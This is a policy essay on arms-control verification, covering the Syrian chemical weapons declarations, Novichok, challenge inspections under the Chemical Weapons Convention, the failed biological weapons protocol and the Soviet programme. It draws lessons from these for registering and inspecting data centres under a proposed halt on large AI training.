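In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American intelligence estimates. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* recounts that the government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, during the civil war, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

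Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false. From 2014 a special OPCW team compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and raised 26 issues over the contradictions it found. Under questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development sites, work on six more warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. By the end of 2024 the team had closed only seven of the issues. The rest involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

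Inspectors also had unusually strong powers at two sites of Syria's military research centre. They were supposed to visit each one twice a year, take samples and enter any room. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them. Six years later they were still asking the government for a credible explanation and couldn't make it give one.

Meanwhile the attacks continued. OPCW investigators blamed Syria's air force for sarin and chlorine attacks, including three in March 2017. The Islamic State also used mustard gas, at Marea in 2015. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind the March 2017 attacks and everything else it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its vote and other rights, the first time they had done this to a member. OPCW investigators still could not enter the country in 2024.

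Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus and spoke of "eleven years of obstruction", as Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports. The new government let the inspectors in and gave them records. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and more than 100 others may have been involved.

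Between November 2025 and January 2026, the teams visited eight undeclared locations and took 15 samples, according to OPCW (2026). Samples from decaying, buried barrels contained two warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and regional fighting forced the inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026.

They returned, and in May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports 18 arrests and says some of the weapons were of the types used at Ghouta in 2013 and in the 2017 attacks. At the Security Council meeting that followed, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". France's delegate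 thought the finds were only beginning to reveal how much Assad had hidden.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the hidden stock (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria's state news agency reported that the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents by October (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). The agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

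### Novichok

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War. The schedules did not list them, and Russia never declared them. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

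Member states then added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, effective 7 June 2020 according to the treaty text published by the OPCW. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the new entries did not cover. The treaty's general ban had applied to all of these chemicals from the start, but inspectors work from states' declarations, which are based on the schedules.

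### What more visits would have fixed

More routine inspections would improve the monitoring of ordinary industrial plants. Visiting every organic-chemical plant once every five years would take about 890 visits a year instead of 137. Inspectors would correct more declarations and could take samples more often, and a company that misused a declared plant would run a much larger risk of being caught. But the OPCW now carries out fewer industry inspections than it did before the pandemic. It carried out 241 a year then, about 80 in both 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024.

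None of this would have exposed the bombs in Syria or the Novichok agents. Routine inspectors go to declared sites, and these weapons were somewhere else. A challenge inspection could have gone to an undeclared site, but no member state asked for one.

Syria is nevertheless a better result for verification than it first appears, because the inspectors said for more than a decade that its declaration was incomplete, and they were right. They could not find the missing weapons while Assad's government controlled the roads, the archives and the witnesses, and their warnings didn't stop the attacks. More surveillance of the population would not have helped, since Assad already ran a police state.

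### A register of data centres

An AI treaty could copy much of the chemical declaration. For each site above some size, the owner would report roughly the following:

| Chemical plant | Data centre |
|---|---|
| Owner, location and purpose | Owner, operator, location and purpose |
| Production capacity | Number and type of AI chips, power supply, and how the chips are networked |
| Amounts made and used last year | Computation spent on training and on inference, with each large training run listed |
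| Plans for next year | Planned training runs |
| Imports and exports | Chips received, sold or scrapped |

A chemical company knows what it makes, but the operator of a data centre that rents out chips may not know what its customers are computing. The register would therefore also have to name customers who rent enough chips for a large training run. It would not need to include people who use a chatbot, or anything they type.

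The length of the register depends on the threshold. If the world has 30 million H100-equivalents, a round number for illustration, the number of sites with at least T chips can't exceed 30 million divided by T. The chip values below use the price given earlier. The last column assumes that every chip runs at full speed, but real training runs take two or three times as long.

| Smallest site on the register | Most sites possible | Value of its chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
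|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 300 | $3 billion | 3 hours |
| 10,000 chips | 3,000 | $300 million | 28 hours |
| 1,000 chips | 30,000 | $30 million | 12 days |
| 16 chips | 1.9 million | $500,000 | 2 years |

The true numbers would be much lower, because many sites are far larger than the minimum. If 99 per cent of the chips were in sites with at least 10,000 each, the remaining 300,000 chips could form at most about 19,000 clusters of 16 or more. The whole register would then have fewer than 22,000 entries, a little over four times the OPCW's list of inspectable sites.

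Inspecting the large sites looks affordable. The OPCW's 200 industry visits took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 per visit. Visiting 3,000 data centres once a year at that rate would take about 15 times as much work. Even 15 times the OPCW's entire budget would be €1.2 billion, roughly the value of the chips in four or five of the smallest of these data centres.

The register may need to cover more than large sites, depending on how much training the halt allows. About 32 H100s running at full speed for a year would reach a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and about 3,200 would reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets the lower ceiling, which explains why it would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 chips. A register that covered clusters this small would include many small companies and university departments, but hardly any private homes.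 A higher ceiling would exclude those companies and departments, but it would also permit more dangerous training.

The Novichok case suggests separating the ban from the list of what must be declared, as the chemical treaty does. A halt could forbid developing AI beyond a stated level of capability by any method, and use chip counts only to decide who must register. If the ban itself depended on chip counts, a new training method that needed far fewer chips would be legal until governments agreed to change the number. Even with a separate ban, governments would have to lower the registration threshold before inspectors could see such work, and the comparable change to the chemical treaty took two years after the Salisbury poisoning.

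### Computation leaves no residue

The comparison with chemical weapons inspections is weakest on physical evidence. Making a chemical weapon contaminates pipes, waste and soil, so an inspector who arrives late may still find something, as the buried barrels in Syria show. A training run leaves the chips looking the same as before. The remaining evidence is mostly digital, and the operator can delete or move the logs and the finished model. An electricity meter may show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

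Unlike chemical weapons work, computation leaves no residue for inspectors to sample. This is less of a problem for routine visits, because chemical inspectors rarely take samples on those, and confirming that a building holds the declared number of chips doesn't require any. The lack of residue matters most when inspectors suspect a violation and try to reconstruct what happened. Inspectors in Syria had samples as well as documents and witnesses, but AI inspectors would have only the last two unless someone had recorded the computation as it happened.

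Inspectors could also miss training that happens between visits. Refitting a chemical plant takes time and leaves signs, but a data centre can switch from permitted inference to forbidden training in minutes, and back again before inspectors arrive. With 10,000 chips, an operator could use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within the five days' notice that most chemical plants get. Annual declarations and occasional visits could therefore establish where the large data centres are and roughly what they contain, but inspectors would also need measurements taken between visits to enforce a limit on training.

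## Inspections on demand and the protection of secrets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection, which sends OPCW inspectors at short notice to any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The United States proposed these inspections, then grew nervous when other governments agreed to them.

### From "anywhere" to managed access

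On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the treaty in Geneva, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The draft included mandatory inspections on request. As in the missile talks, the United States had second thoughts about giving Soviet inspectors the same rights. Time quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the thought of them in an American missile factory "drove our people up the wall". When Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed extremely strict inspections of chemical and missile sites, American negotiators eased their own demands.

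According to the Italian institute IAI, the chemical industry feared for its trade secrets and governments feared for their military secrets. A 1991 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, concluded that inspecting American sites under the draft treaty would pose "unprecedented legal difficulties".

Britain tested inspections on demand by holding six practice inspections at its own sites, including nuclear ones. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), written by a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes the exercises. A British minister afterwards told the Geneva conference that the country could open all its sites to inspectors.

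Johan Molander, writing in the same bulletin, identifies China and the United States as the two holdouts in 1990. China wanted to limit inspections to "relevant" sites and have the treaty's governing council approve each one. Molander objects that the council would have no independent information, and that the delay would give a violator time to clear the site. The United States, now under President Bush, would not state a position and seemed to be moving towards a right to refuse inspections.

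In July 1991 the United States proposed new inspection rules, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia. That month a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" remained essential, but did not repeat the member's phrase (Hansard, 1991). Australia offered a compromise text in March 1992, and the treaty opened for signature in January 1993. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper that opposed the treaty, counts the loss of "any time, anywhere" as a unilateral American concession.

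Under the final text, inspectors can still go anywhere, but they have to negotiate what they see once inside, an arrangement called managed access.

### From request to report

The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and the Executive Council at the same time. It must say which part of the treaty it thinks the other state is breaking and why. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both sit on the Council, nine absences among the other members are enough to let the inspection go ahead. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada, in *The Challenge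 Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, therefore regards approval as almost automatic.

No inspector may come from the accusing country or the host country. The accuser may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report will record the refusal. The host can also propose a wider perimeter than the accuser requested. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter becomes final.

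The timetable below shows the latest permitted times for an undeclared site. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies.

| Hours after inspectors reach the country | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The host learns which site they want |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | Inspectors arrive at the perimeter and take over the exits |
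| 108 | Inspectors enter |
| 192 | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours |

Inspectors can enter a declared site within about 27 hours if the host accepts the perimeter. The director-general forwards the final report within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

The host of an undeclared site may have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. Asada cites experts who think this is tolerable, because chemical agents leave traces in equipment even after extensive cleaning. While waiting to enter, inspectors can sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may check lorries on the way out, but not people or private cars. Tucker (2002) points out in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the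 Chemical Weapons Convention* that employees could therefore drive away with incriminating papers. His report covers a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection.

### Inside a nuclear weapons site

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists what a host may do to protect unrelated secrets. The host can put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict chemical analysis to listed substances, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to an area. A host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the accusation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material.

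Britain tried this at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors choose 20 per cent of the visible bunkers to inspect. Some of those contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited while staff covered the sensitive parts.

At another site, where Britain designed and made components for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and again offered access to 20 per cent of them. They covered sensitive equipment only if it was too small to contain anything relevant to chemical weapons. Although one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, Cooper reports that the team could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

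Inspectors who can freely choose which zones to search are likely to find a large violation, such as a stockpile, but likely to miss a single laboratory. If they choose eight zones out of forty, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding something that occupies one zone, 50 per cent if it occupies three, and 92 per cent if it occupies ten. Cooper's view that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building is therefore true only of large violations.

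In the workshop's scenario, the host opened five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. Some participants thought the inspectors should not have agreed to a random choice, because it works best for spaces that look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of bunkers. Several would have walked through the whole building first, with the doors open, and then picked five rooms.

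### What the trials found

By 2002 at least seven other countries had held trials, including the United States, India and Pakistan. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that no building is too sensitive to allow some form of access. The British trials are better evidence about protecting secrets than about detecting weapons, since protecting secrets was one of their main aims and the published accounts come from the hosts. The national trials also used teams of only about ten people, and a large site might need many more.

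Hiding too much backfired. In the early British trials, inspectors had to argue over every doorway, and they became more suspicious when a building they had struggled to get into turned out to be empty. In one trial, the host confined an over-inquisitive observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of a cover-up. Hosts who seemed too helpful also aroused suspicion.

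The trials also exposed practical weaknesses. In one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so inspectors concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75 per cent of what they heard.

Chemical analysis has limits as well. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site. It also protects secrets with software that hides part of each result. At the strictest setting, the instrument shows only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, and the analyst can't tell whether the match is exact or whether the machine is working. Tucker expects inspectors to find suspicious discrepancies more often than a shell filled with nerve agent.

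### Why nobody has requested one

No state requested a challenge inspection between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's director-general reminded the Council in October 2025 that the organisation's staff cannot start one themselves. Governments have instead asked for special missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

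One explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations. Asada considers deterrence the main purpose of the system, and the threat may well have discouraged some governments. But it didn't stop Syria from hiding weapons for more than a decade, and governments still suspected each other of violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

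Tucker mentions fear of a retaliatory request. That fear could explain American restraint, because the United States has many secret sites. It explains British restraint less well, because Britain had announced that it could open all of its secret sites.

Requesting an inspection is also risky for the accuser. Inspectors need fairly precise information, and whatever the accuser tells the Council is likely to leak, which could expose the accuser's spies. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can claim that the inspection cleared it. A private complaint is less risky, and Mathews, an Australian who helped draft the treaty, quotes an American statement from 2003 that such consultations had worked "often with great success".

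*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes. The inspection might well have been inconclusive, given how Assad's government treated the inspectors it had already admitted.

Governments seldom publish their reasons for not acting, so this evidence is circumstantial. Fear of an inconclusive result and the risk to intelligence sources seem to fit more of these cases than deterrence or retaliation does.

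The problem has grown worse because no state has ever requested such an inspection, so the first request would now be a diplomatic event. Participants in the 2002 workshop wanted one or two inspections a year, partly to make them normal. In 2025, 51 of the 193 members still hadn't told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their territory. An AI treaty could avoid the same disuse by giving each state a yearly allowance of short-notice visits that it could use without accusing anyone.

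### Warrants, refusals and samples

Members can request an inspection of "any facility or location", which could in principle include a private house. The treaty lets a host country follow its constitutional rules on property and searches, as long as it doesn't use them to hide a violation.

In the United States, the owner of a site may refuse consent, and the government must then seek a criminal warrant, with a separate one for each unwilling owner. An American judge would require probable cause, a higher standard than the "concern" that is enough in The Hague, and the accuser might have to reveal intelligence to meet it. Most other countries don't require a magistrate's warrant.

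Congress added two further protections. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 on the condition that samples collected in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

The power to refuse contradicts the treaty, which gives the host no such right. If Washington can refuse, other governments can claim the same exception. The rule on samples also matters because the OPCW's restricted software reports only listed chemicals, and the Novichok agents were not listed until 2020. Inspectors would have to send a suspicious sample to an outside laboratory, which the American rule would require to be in the country they were investigating. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, complained more broadly that American lapses in carrying out the treaty were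 causing "a ripple effect of implementation problems".

The warrant requirement is a much smaller drawback, and it partly answers the constitutional objection to inspecting AI companies. A challenge inspection is much closer to an ordinary police search than to pervasive surveillance, because it concerns one named place, needs a stated reason, and goes before an American judge if the owner objects.

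### Opening a data centre

The operator of a data centre would want to protect its model weights (the parameters of a trained model), its algorithms and its customers' data. A government would want to protect military work. Most of these secrets are invisible to someone who walks between the racks with the screens off, but some of the questions an inspector might ask would expose them:

| Question | How inspectors could answer it | What they might learn besides |
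|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips are there, and of what type? | Count the servers and open some at random | The site's total capacity |
| Do the chips perform as declared? | Run a standard test on chips they choose | Very little, if the operator clears the chips first |
| Could the chips work together on a large training run? | Trace the cables and check the power and cooling | Parts of the operator's design |
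| What did the chips compute last month? | Read logs and code | Algorithms and possibly customers' data |
| Is there a copy of the model elsewhere? | No reliable method on site | – |

Random selection suits data centres because their servers look alike. A site with 10,000 chips, at eight per server, has 1,250 servers. If the host had misdescribed 5 per cent of them, inspectors who opened 63 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misdescribed server. If the host had misdescribed only one, their chance of finding it would be 5 per cent, but one server hardly matters at a site of that size.

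Challenge inspections would be most useful against secret data centres. If a treaty requires owners to register large clusters, an unregistered cluster is a violation whatever it has been computing, so inspectors don't need to read any of its data. A host with five days' warning could still have trouble hiding the cluster. Servers for 10,000 chips weigh well over 100 tonnes, so moving them would take a convoy of lorries that satellites might spot, and the transformers and cooling equipment would probably stay behind.

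Counting chips can also clear a small site. If inspectors find only thirty H100s, too few to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, and records confirm that the site never had more, they can conclude that no training run there exceeded that ceiling in the past year.

At a large declared data centre, the same visit would reveal much less. The host's right to log off computers, which is harmless at most chemical plants, would let it hide the activity under investigation. The operator could delete logs during the five days, or send a model out over a cable while inspectors watched the gates. A treaty could require operators to preserve their records from the moment of notice, but inspectors could trust those records only if they had an independent check on the computations. Inspectors would also need expertise in forensic computing. According to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit experts in that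 field in 2002.

Military data centres pose a further difficulty because inspectors would need to know how many chips each site holds, which determines how large a training run is possible. At the Royal Air Force station, random selection kept inspectors from learning how much the bunkers held in total, but they did not need the total because they were looking for any chemical weapons at all. For military data centres, governments would have to disclose at least an upper limit on the number of chips at each site and let inspectors check it. Exempting those sites would leave room for forbidden training in the buildings that rivals trust least.

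## Why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, and almost every country belongs to it, but its members have never agreed to inspections. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the treaty's small secretariat in Geneva, counts 189 members and four states that have signed but not ratified. The encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* lists Israel, Egypt and Syria among the eight states outside the treaty.

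When diplomats drafted the treaty in 1971, the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and Western governments thought they could do without them. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. Many officials considered the weapons unreliable in battle, so they didn't expect a country that cheated to gain much.

### A ban on purposes

Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccination does.) They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, it forbids everything relevant to it unless the holder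 has a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. Analysts call this the general purpose criterion.

A ban like this doesn't go out of date. The biological weapons treaty covered genetically engineered germs before anyone had made one, whereas the chemical weapons treaty's lists did not include the Novichok agents until 2020.

An inspector can't recognise a breach by looking at organisms or equipment. A government that wants to test vaccines or detectors against anthrax needs some anthrax. Measuring amounts doesn't help much either, because a laboratory can grow more from a small, easily justified sample. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon.

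Finding equipment that also has peaceful uses can be weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose one of 1,000 sites belongs to such a programme, and inspectors find a type of fermenter there and at 300 innocent sites. The chance that a given site with this fermenter is the guilty one is 1 in 301, or about 0.3 per cent. If only three innocent sites had the fermenter, the chance would be 1 in 4. Almost no innocent site would have a stock of sarin, so finding one would be much stronger evidence.

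To find out what a fermenter is for, inspectors have to read the laboratory's records and ask its staff who pays for the work, why they chose that organism and where the product goes. This is more intrusive than measuring a tank, and a government that controls the records and the staff can prepare the answers. Even so, the inspections scrutinize a limited number of specialists, not the general population.

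The treaty also doesn't ban research, so a government with a suspicious project can argue that it has not yet begun to develop anything.

### Consultation, complaints and voluntary reports

A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations, including a meeting of all members. Cuba asked for a meeting in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and Russia asked for one in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The members did not agree on a conclusion at either meeting.

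A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation (Arms Control Association, *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*). When Russia complained in late 2022, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the Russian charges among the events that led governments to take up verification again.

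Since 1987 members have also sent one another annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The measures are not legally binding, and according to *BWC confidence building measures*, fewer than half of the members sent a report in any year until 2021. Participation has since improved, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024.

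In August 2025, Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told members that 35 of them had never sent a report and that about 65 per cent of that year's reports were open only to other governments (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). He also cited a survey of roughly 60 officials responsible for the treaty in their own countries, in which 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports and 7 per cent said they did so regularly. He reminded the meeting that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Nobody is assigned to check them, so a false report carries little risk.

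### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures. Some would work from a distance, such as satellite images, surveys of scientific publications and exchanges of data. Others would require access to a site, such as interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations of staff and permanent monitoring.

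VEREX reported in 1993 that no single measure could reliably separate forbidden work from permitted work. The experts thought some measures would work better in combination. An interview, for example, is more useful if the inspector can compare the answers with the site's declaration. VEREX therefore gave governments grounds to negotiate, but it did not find that they could detect all, or even most, violations.

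Talks on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have created an international inspectorate similar to the OPCW, with these main tools:

| Tool | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports on biodefence, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites |
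| Random visits | About two weeks' notice and up to two days at a declared site, with the host deciding what visitors could see |
| Clarification | Questions about a doubtful or missing declaration, followed if necessary by a visit that the host could refuse |
| Investigations | Short-notice inspection of a suspected site, or of an area where someone may have used a biological weapon |

The draft protocol's rules for investigating a suspected site were weaker than those for a chemical challenge inspection, which goes ahead by default. A majority of the council members voting would have had to approve the investigation.

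During these years, Canadian and Dutch experts held a trial visit at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held practice inspections at pharmaceutical and research sites. The British reported that visitors could check a declaration without learning a company's trade secrets. None of the hosts was hiding a weapons programme, so the trials could not show how often visitors would find one.

### The American refusal

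On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even if it were reworded. He argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. A violator could work on weapons at an undeclared site, or at a declared vaccine plant where a visitor with two days and limited access would see nothing unusual.

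Mahley also said the protocol would endanger biodefence work and confidential business information. The United States had the most to lose because its biodefence programme and biotechnology industry were both large. Visitors to a defence laboratory might learn which diseases the country could not yet protect its soldiers against. American drug companies had opposed random visits for years. A company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe it uses in production, and a visitor could carry that away on a swab.

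Defenders of the protocol replied that no arms treaty catches every violation. They argued that even imperfect visits would force a cheat to keep up a false story for years in front of experts who might notice a mistake. Without a protocol, a government with suspicions could only complain to a body in which the accused might hold a veto. Defenders also said that hosts could protect their secrets by controlling access during random visits, and that many companies already admitted government inspectors to check product safety. Britain and other countries with their own biodefence programmes were willing to accept the rules.

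American objectors called the visits both too weak and too intrusive. Coe and Vaynman's model shows how both objections could be right, because the least access that would expose a violation may be more than a host can safely allow. Defenders of the visits had the stronger argument about company secrets, since the practice visits supported them. They had less evidence on detection, where no trial had tested their case.

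Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects. A Pentagon agency had built a small plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to learn how easily someone else could do so unnoticed. The plant produced only harmless bacteria. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said both projects were defensive and therefore legal, but the United States had not mentioned either in its annual reports. The Nevada plant supports the American view that a small facility is hard to spot. Both projects also show how much a government may have to explain when the legality of its work depends on its intentions.

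The negotiators worked by consensus, so one major power's refusal was enough to stop them. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending their mandate, and the talks have never resumed.

### From 2022 to December 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" but does not commit members to adopting any.

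In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised most specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. According to Fluegel, Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel saw a chance to gain American support for the treaty, even though no expert expected AI alone to solve the verification problem.

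Little came of it. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, recounts that the United States published no plan and submitted no paper to the working group. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He did not turn to verification until the last paragraph of his speech, and he did not connect it to AI.

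Software could help analysts go through large amounts of evidence, but the convention gives nobody the right to collect that evidence. A government that refuses to let inspectors into its laboratories would probably also refuse to give software access to the laboratories' databases.

By February 2026, governments clearly agreed that the next review conference, due in 2027, should set up another working group, this one on compliance and verification. CBW Events reports that they still disagreed about what it should discuss. Some insisted that verification works only if all of it is legally binding, while others wanted to combine binding and voluntary measures. The United States wanted to concentrate on the basic ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Other countries wanted to cover every provision, including the promise to share biology for peaceful uses.

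By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Any state can go back on its agreement to a paragraph if the whole report fails, so that figure overstates how close they are. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as deeply contested, with some states wanting easier access to materials and others wanting to keep the right to refuse it. In August, the United States again questioned the words "legally-binding".

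The working group's last session begins on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the session succeeds, the working group's report will recommend new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, as well as the group on verification. Inspections would still require years of negotiation.

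### How much of this applies to AI training

A halt on AI can avoid much of the difficulty by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would have to establish what the chips had computed, but would not have to determine the developer's intent.

Exceptions, such as the one for medical technology in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, make compliance depend on purpose again. Inspectors would again have to read research plans and question staff, this time to judge whether a large "medical" model really was one, since a model trained on chemistry, biology and computer code might be useful for much else. The draft's ban on research that advances toward superintelligence has the same weakness as the biological ban, because the same experiment might make an AI model safer or more capable.

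Scale is the main advantage that verifying an AI halt has over verifying a ban on biological weapons. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as 10,000 or more American homes. A biological weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building and needs little that a hospital or brewery doesn't have. Chips also can't multiply as pathogens can, so an inspector who counts the chips at a site can work out the most its owner could compute there in a year. Counting vials reveals very little about how much a laboratory could grow.

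This advantage ends once training is finished, because a developer can keep the model by hiding a single copy, much as a weapons program can keep a pathogen by hiding a single vial. Verification therefore has to work before or during training.

The difference in scale may also shrink. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years. Forty H100s fit in five servers, and finding those in a university basement would be about as weak a sign of a violation as finding a fermenter.

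## How the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden

The Soviet Union was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention when the treaty took effect in 1975, and other governments took about fifteen years to get evidence strong enough to confront it. Critics of global agreements, such as Thierer, cite the case as a warning. Much of what outsiders know comes from scientists who worked in the programme's nominally civilian half. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the papers on the programme's founding are still secret, and that the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny it.

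### A civilian front

The programme began around 1928. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a major expansion at the end of 1971, as Moscow was agreeing to ban biological weapons. The treaty opened for signature a few months later.

Zilinskas traces the decision largely to two men. Yefim Smirnov, a general with a medical background, ran the army's biological weapons work and wanted to keep it going. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science had fallen behind. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal.

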